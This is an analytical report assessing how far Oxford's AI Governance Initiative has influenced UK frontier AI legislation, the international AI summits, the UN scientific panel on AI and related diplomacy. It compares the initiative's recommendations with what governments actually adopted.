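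The briefing can't have shaped the report, because a committee has to settle its text before publishing. For example, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report on AI safety, was ordered to be printed on 10 November and published on 18 November, according to its front pages. On a similar timetable, the science committee would have finished its report about a week before Trager and Awad spoke. The School discloses the one-day gap, and "echo" doesn't quite claim causation, but a hurried reader could take it that way.

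Oxford could still have influenced the committee by sending it written evidence earlier in the inquiry. The School's article mentions no such submission, although one would have made its case much stronger. The article also calls the research "new evidence", which suggests that at least the figures had not reached Parliament before.

A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that almost anyone writing about technology sovereignty in June would have used the same example. The US government had restricted Anthropic's newest models on 12 June, and both the researchers and the committee cited this. The committee used the restrictions to show how precarious Britain's position was, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

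The committee also wrote about a broader subject, criticising the government for having no clear strategy for choosing scientific partners, losing start-ups to foreign investors and protecting British research poorly. It questioned the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, under which Britain can have a sovereign capability without owning every layer of the technology. Computer Weekly doesn't mention the estimate of how much computing capacity Britain controls or the joint frontier project, the most distinctive parts of the Oxford briefing.

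The researchers presented their case to MPs and peers in person, with travel and other support from a Research England fund for policy work. Some of those politicians may use the material later. The government has not yet taken up the larger proposal to build a frontier model with other countries, and Burnham's 30 November announcement on AI did not mention it.

### The frontier AI bill

AIGI had a better chance of influencing a law the government was still writing. Since 2022 the UK had relied on existing regulators to deal with particular uses of AI. It set up AISI in 2023 but did not regulate how companies develop frontier models, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history published by GovAI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes that promise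 in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and urges the present government to keep it.

In December 2024 AIGI published *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, the conclusions of an expert meeting on the planned bill, by Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024). They started from the premise that a British law would have to deal with companies around the world. They thought it could do so partly by example, since few countries had yet regulated frontier AI and others might copy a good law. It could also have a "London Effect", in which companies change what they do abroad because of a rule in Britain.

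If Britain required an outside test costing £20 million before each model's release, a developer making £300 million a year from British customers would pay for it. If the developer sold the same model everywhere, Canadian customers would also benefit from any fault the testers found. But if the test took two months, the developer could release the model untested in Canada immediately and wait two months to release it in Britain. The London Effect is therefore likely to be strongest for rules that don't delay a release, such as a duty to keep good records or protect a model from theft.

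Caputo and colleagues also wanted the law to cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. To limit this power, the UK would accept assurances from credible foreign regulators where it could, and act directly only in an emergency. They argued that this would also help British business, because most of the rules would fall on a few large foreign companies, and a small British firm that built a product on another company's frontier model could rely on the developer having dealt with the worst risks.

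Two years later, the government has followed little of this advice:

| Recommendation in December 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a frontier AI law early and set an example | The government has not introduced one and wants an international agreement first |
| Cover foreign companies that could seriously harm the UK | The government proposed powers over foreign AI companies in October 2026 |
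| Rely on assurances from foreign regulators | Ministers are seeking common standards through the G20 |
| Make AISI an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers | AISI is still part of a government department |
| Offer free evaluations to developers of open-weight models | The Prime Minister has offered AI companies AISI's help with evaluations, without singling out open-weight models |

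The closest match is the proposal of October 2026. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government had added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. By Smith's account, the clause would give the government very broad discretion, while Caputo and colleagues wanted a narrower power tied to foreseeable harm. Almost every frontier developer is foreign, so the government would not have needed an Oxford paper to see that regulating them requires powers abroad.

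Officials also received more than one kind of advice from Oxford. Ahead of the same bill, Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute co-wrote a report with the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and urged the government to give existing regulators the resources and expertise to deal with AI. Jakob Mökander of the think tank, who also co-wrote the AIGI paper, called a narrow bill on frontier safety "a good first step", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*.

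### Agreement first, law later

The bill has been repeatedly delayed. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that the government could not confirm its timing. A year later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including no legal power to obtain a model before release or to halt its deployment. Its recommendations included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

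Burnham has put the international part first. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and people who would misuse AI should be kept from getting it. AIGI's researchers support similar aims, but so do most people who work on AI safety.

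The government intends to seek international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces any dedicated law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release.

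Reynolds worries most that companies would respond by withholding their best models from Britain, the reverse of the London Effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American systems because of a new regulator. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

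The EU's experience gives Byrne some support, since the leading American companies still sell there and most of them signed its Code of Practice. But the EU is a much larger market, so a company would lose less by leaving Britain. Its decision would also depend on the rule. A company would be unlikely to leave over a duty to report serious incidents, but it might over a compulsory test that delayed every release.

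The voluntary system is also less safe than Reynolds implies. AISI relies on the laboratories' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its early access has been under threat. A British law would give AISI a right to see models that companies want to sell in the UK, but it would not help if the US government ordered those companies to withhold them from AISI.

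Caputo and colleagues agree with the government that Britain can't regulate frontier AI by itself. They disagree about whether a British law should come before or after an international agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. If either refuses, the government could end 2027 without an international agreement or a British law.

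## Has the research influenced the AI summits and the UN?

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and the UN has set up an AI scientific panel. AIGI has advised on both. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin School wrote that AIGI was "helping set the agenda" for the fourth summit, in New Delhi. But the New Delhi declaration left out frontier AI, which AIGI had wanted at the centre of the series. The UN panel is closer to what AIGI's researchers asked for, although the UN was already planning it when they first wrote about the idea.

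### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | AIGI's part | Main result | Signatories of the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AIGI was two months old | First international declaration on the safety of advanced AI | 29 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Robert Trager argued for an international reporting regime | Safety commitments by AI companies | 11 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Launched a report, spoke on panels, published a plan for future summits | Declaration on a much wider range of subjects | 60, without the United States |
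| New Delhi, February 2026 | Held an official pre-summit event | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | 92, including the United States and China |

The first three counts come from Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), and the last from the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The Seoul figure is misleadingly low because it covers only a small group of leaders who met online. Ministers from all the Bletchley participants also attended.

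At the Seoul summit, Trager wanted AI developers and compute providers to report on their work under international rules. The summit's main result was a set of voluntary promises. Companies from several continents, including Chinese ones, agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes the promises' practical effect as limited. Several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised.

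The French organisers added subjects such as culture and the future of work to the Paris summit. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the summit replaced the caution of the earlier meetings with "boosterism".

AIGI's claim about setting the agenda refers to "Science, Safety and Society", a closed meeting it organised in New Delhi in autumn 2025 with two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported that India's technology ministry designated the meeting an official pre-summit event. The guests included the Indian government's chief scientific adviser and the official who runs IndiaAI, so AIGI reached people who could have acted on its advice.

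A few months later, those people produced a very different document, the New Delhi declaration. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its section on trustworthy AI recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The AI companies also made new commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists as safety commitments. They agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages and settings. IAPS calls these promises "fairly mild" compared with those from Seoul.

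IAPS is not completely independent of AIGI, because one of its researchers co-wrote AIGI's plan for the summits and another is an AIGI affiliate. But anyone can check IAPS's main point against the declaration.

India wanted a broad agreement that served developing countries, and it got one that both the United States and China could sign. The agreement was a reasonable achievement for India as host, but it was not what AIGI had recommended. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global institutions for AI.

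### AIGI's plan for the summits

AIGI published its plan for the summits, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit and too late to change it. In it, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued that the summits should concentrate on "advanced AI", meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones available. The G7, G20, OECD and UN all discussed AI, but none specialised in these systems.

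The plan had 30 authors, who did not necessarily agree with every recommendation. They included Trager, Yoshua Bengio, researchers from Chinese institutions and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley. Organisers of the earlier summits also took part in a workshop that informed the plan, so it drew on more practical experience than most academic proposals.

The main idea of *The Future of the AI Summit Series* was to divide each summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group would negotiate about the governance of advanced AI. The paper names the EU and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, as potential members. Leading AI companies could attend as observers. In Track 2, a much larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public.

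The purpose was to get agreements that had some substance without shutting out most of the world. A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose each government has a 98% chance of accepting a demanding clause and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept it is

16 members: 0.98^16 ≈ 72%

92 members: 0.98^92 ≈ 16%

Real governments don't decide independently, and some matter far more than others. The United States refused to sign in Paris, and its delegation rejected global governance of AI at New Delhi. Track 1 would include both the United States and China, so a smaller group would remove many possible objectors but keep the two that are hardest to satisfy. It might still help with detailed work, such as agreeing on how to test models, where the size of the group matters more.

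Giving companies a place in Track 1 is also open to challenge. Companies know the technology and would have to carry out much of what governments agreed, but civil society groups would not be guaranteed a place, and two of the plan's authors worked for Google DeepMind. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* recommends nearly the opposite, "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together.

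### How much of the plan did governments adopt?

| Recommendation in early 2025 | Position in December 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the focus on advanced AI | The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention it | No |
| Divide the summits into two tracks | The authors were still arguing for this in July 2026 | No |
| Hold a summit every year, with a smaller meeting in between | The next summit will be 16 months after the last | No |
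| Choose hosts two years ahead, through bids and a vote by Track 1 members | Hosts named up to 2028, but no Track 1 to vote | Partly |
| Have past, present and future hosts plan together | The host for 2028 will co-chair the 2027 summit | Partly |
| Let a committee of Track 1 members set an agenda for several years | Each host still sets the agenda | No |
| Keep a small permanent team between summits | The secretariat is still ad hoc | No |
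| Build regular links with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes | The UN now has its own dialogue on AI | Not shown |

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update to the plan, AIGI researchers Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on informal structures, which limited its long-term effect on policy. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings. The Global Network Initiative also found that the summits lacked a central secretariat and a coordinating body.

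The hosting arrangements most closely match what AIGI wanted. According to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), the United Arab Emirates announced in February 2026 that it would co-chair the 2027 summit with Switzerland and host the 2028 summit. AIGI had wanted governments to name the next three hosts within six months, but they took about a year.

This is weak evidence of influence, since governments like hosting prestigious events and have good reason to announce them early. Overlap between hosts wasn't new, because Britain had helped South Korea run the Seoul summit. Switzerland is also not on the list of potential Track 1 members, who were supposed to host. However, it does fit another of the plan's suggestions, that organisers favour neutral venues.

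Governments have departed most from AIGI's advice on how often to hold summits. After Paris, de Zoete said in an AIGI newsletter that "we need summits every 6 months", even if some were small or partly online, because companies were releasing new models every quarter. The plan itself proposed only annual summits, with interim meetings for ministers and technical experts. The gap between summits has grown each time, from under seven months to nearly nine, then 12 and now 16. At the pace de Zoete described, companies will release about five generations of models between New Delhi and the next summit.

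The plan explains well why governments have changed so little. A president or prime minister puts effort into a summit partly because it can serve national priorities. If a committee fixed the agenda years ahead, the series would be more consistent, but the host's leader might lose interest. To avoid this, the plan leaves hosts in charge of Track 2 and gives them the final say over their summit's results. This could also undo the plan, because a host with little interest in frontier AI could still let Track 1 produce nothing.

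The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its priorities are seizing the opportunities of AI and fostering "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who directed CERN for ten years, is helping to shape it. The organisers are holding preparatory events open to researchers and have deliberately left room for new developments, so AIGI has another chance to influence a summit. A separate session for the leading AI countries would be much better evidence of its influence than a general reference to safety.

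### Two kinds of scientific report

Participants at the 2023 Bletchley summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in 2026, according to the British law firm Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published*.

In July 2024, AIGI and the Carnegie Endowment brought experts together to discuss how this work should fit with the UN's. The resulting paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), started from the view that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement. It recommended that the UN produce periodic reports with deep involvement from its member states, while a separate international body continued to publish annual assessments of the risks from advanced AI.

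The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that the effects of AI are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in rivalry between states. Governments are more likely to accept a report's findings if they help to produce it, but almost 200 of them can't review a text quickly. A small group of scientists can publish before the evidence goes out of date, though a government that had no part in the work can more easily ignore it. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, published on an OECD website, called dividing the work between the two "the beginnings of a solution".

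The world now has roughly the arrangement that AIGI and Carnegie described. But the safety report already existed in interim form, and the UN was already planning a panel. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* noted both in July 2024, a month before the AIGI and Carnegie paper came out. At most, AIGI and Carnegie may have helped keep the report and the panel separate. That would be useful, because governments could easily have asked why they needed Bengio's report once the UN had its own.

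AIGI's best connection to the safety report is Claire Dennis, a research affiliate who led the July workshop. According to AIGI's December 2024 newsletter, she joined the UK AI Safety Institute as the report's strategy lead. The job gave her a direct way to apply the workshop's ideas. It also gave her an interest in the report's survival, which is relevant to reading a paper that recommends continuing it. Another affiliate, Sören Mindermann, was scientific lead of the report's first edition, but AIGI announced his affiliation ten months after it appeared.

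### The panel the UN created

Work on the UN's scientific panel on AI began well before AIGI offered detailed advice on it. The Secretary-General set up an advisory body on AI in 2023, and its final recommendations included a scientific panel and a global dialogue. UN members accepted both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led "an arduous process" of negotiating the terms, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025).

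*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI: Balancing Rigor and Legitimacy* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) addressed the panel's form and function during these negotiations. Morse and colleagues revised the paper to take account of a UN draft from 19 March, and AIGI published it on 2 May 2025. The General Assembly did not adopt the final resolution until August, so negotiators had time to use the advice. Influence is therefore more plausible here than in the case of the plan for the Paris summit.

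The panel has 40 members. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports that more than 2,600 people answered an open call. The Secretary-General proposed the 40 to the General Assembly for appointment. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments.

This design is meant to balance rigour and legitimacy. The open call and members' service in a personal capacity protect the science, while the General Assembly's role gives governments some ownership. But almost anyone designing such a body would have aimed for the same balance. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the tension between scientific credibility and political approval as the central dilemma of any institution that links science to policy.

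The panel's broad mandate fits the wide-ranging UN assessment that AIGI and Carnegie had recommended. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, the Secretary-General said the panel would help to close the "AI knowledge gap" and assess AI's real effects "across economies and societies".

The panel presented its first, preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to IISD, the panel warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio's report covers many of the same topics, so the two bodies' work overlaps more than the 2024 paper proposed. Some overlap may be useful, because a government that distrusts one group of experts might accept the same conclusion from another.

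In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made the more basic criticism that the panel had not explained how it would secure and demonstrate its independence. Unless it did both, they argued, it would be hard to distinguish from the many interest groups in AI governance. Morse, Trager and Lall had therefore identified the right problem, which the UN has not yet solved.

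### Work with ITU

AIGI's steadiest relationship in the UN system is with ITU, which runs the annual AI for Good conference in Geneva. Trager organised and moderated the conference's first AI Governance Day in 2024. The following year AIGI added three panels on AI safety to the main programme and held two workshops on trustworthy AI. Participants included officials from France, Japan and Singapore, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and standards bodies.

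The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) says its panels at a UN conference raised "voices that would otherwise have been overlooked". By choosing speakers, it influenced what the audience heard. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* criticizes the conference for "corporate capture", reporting that almost half of the speakers one year came from technology companies. AIGI's workshops gave those companies another opportunity to meet officials, though on a subject the conference might otherwise have neglected.

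ITU's annual governance report for 2025 calls the AI summits "the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance" and mentions recommendations to make the series more formal. AIGI helped write the report, so it isn't independent evidence that the UN agency endorses AIGI's plan.

### Unofficial talks with Chinese experts

AIGI has helped run several "Track II" dialogues, in which experts from rival countries talk without representing their governments. In 2024, AIGI and Yale Law School brought together people from American, British and Chinese technology companies to discuss regulating large AI models. In 2025, AIGI hosted Chinese, British, European and American legal scholars in Oxford, where they discussed copyright, data protection and the state of AI law.

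AIGI held a meeting in Shanghai on 25 July 2025, alongside China's World AI Conference, with the Oxford China Policy Lab, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and Tsinghua University. Experts from the UK, the United States and China discussed how to spot new dangers from advanced AI, how to warn one another early, and what to do in an emergency.

Such a meeting could be valuable even without a joint statement. If an AI system started attacking hospital networks in several countries and nobody knew who had released it, American and Chinese officials might each suspect the other country. Experts on each side would have a better chance of preventing a false accusation if they already knew whom to call and what evidence the other side would believe. The two governments have had few official meetings on AI, so unofficial contacts may be more useful than in a field with regular diplomacy.

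However, there is no public sign that either government has adopted an emergency procedure from the workshop. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the two governments moving further apart in 2026. A small workshop could hardly have reversed that, so it doesn't show that the dialogue failed.

### The American AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for public comments on a national AI plan. In its submission, AIGI recommended investment in infrastructure and computing power, rules based on what models can do, and careful management of access to strategically important AI.

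The White House published the plan that July. Its three parts covered speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The plan also called for the government to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models. Torres and Richards (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describe how officials have since promoted American AI technology as a global standard.

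The plan and the submission agree on infrastructure and, to some extent, on testing models for dangerous capabilities. This is weak evidence of influence, because American technology companies had been asking for more infrastructure long before AIGI wrote its submission, and the government already had an institute that tested models. The administration's overall approach has been the opposite of AIGI's. It has promoted exports and rejected the sort of international institutions that Trager has spent years designing.

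### Does convening count as influence?

Meetings can change what people do even when no document records the effect. At Seoul, for example, companies agreed to present their safety frameworks in Paris, which gave them a deadline. Velasco and colleagues argue that the summits strengthened safety teams inside the companies, presumably because those teams could now tell their managers that governments expected something of them. AIGI's workshops might have similar effects on a smaller scale. An official may hear an idea in Oxford and use it two years later without remembering where it came from.

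This argument is reasonable, but it makes influence almost impossible to disprove. AIGI's record would look much the same if it were only good at getting invited. Summit hosts like to have well-known universities at their events and can give a researcher a place on a panel without taking any advice. AIGI was also rarely the only organisation involved. The Carnegie Endowment or its Indian centre took part in the 2024 workshop, the Paris report, the Shanghai meeting and the New Delhi event, so Carnegie could claim much of the same credit.

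AIGI has clearly had access to policymakers. It says Trager contributed to expert groups at the OECD and UNESCO in 2024. Some affiliates also took official posts. The evidence of influence beyond access is weakest for the summits, where AIGI made specific public recommendations that the hosts mostly did not follow. The talks with Chinese experts make a better case for convening, because their main purpose was to build contacts and prepare for emergencies. AIGI could best show that it had changed a decision by getting an organiser or negotiator to identify that decision.
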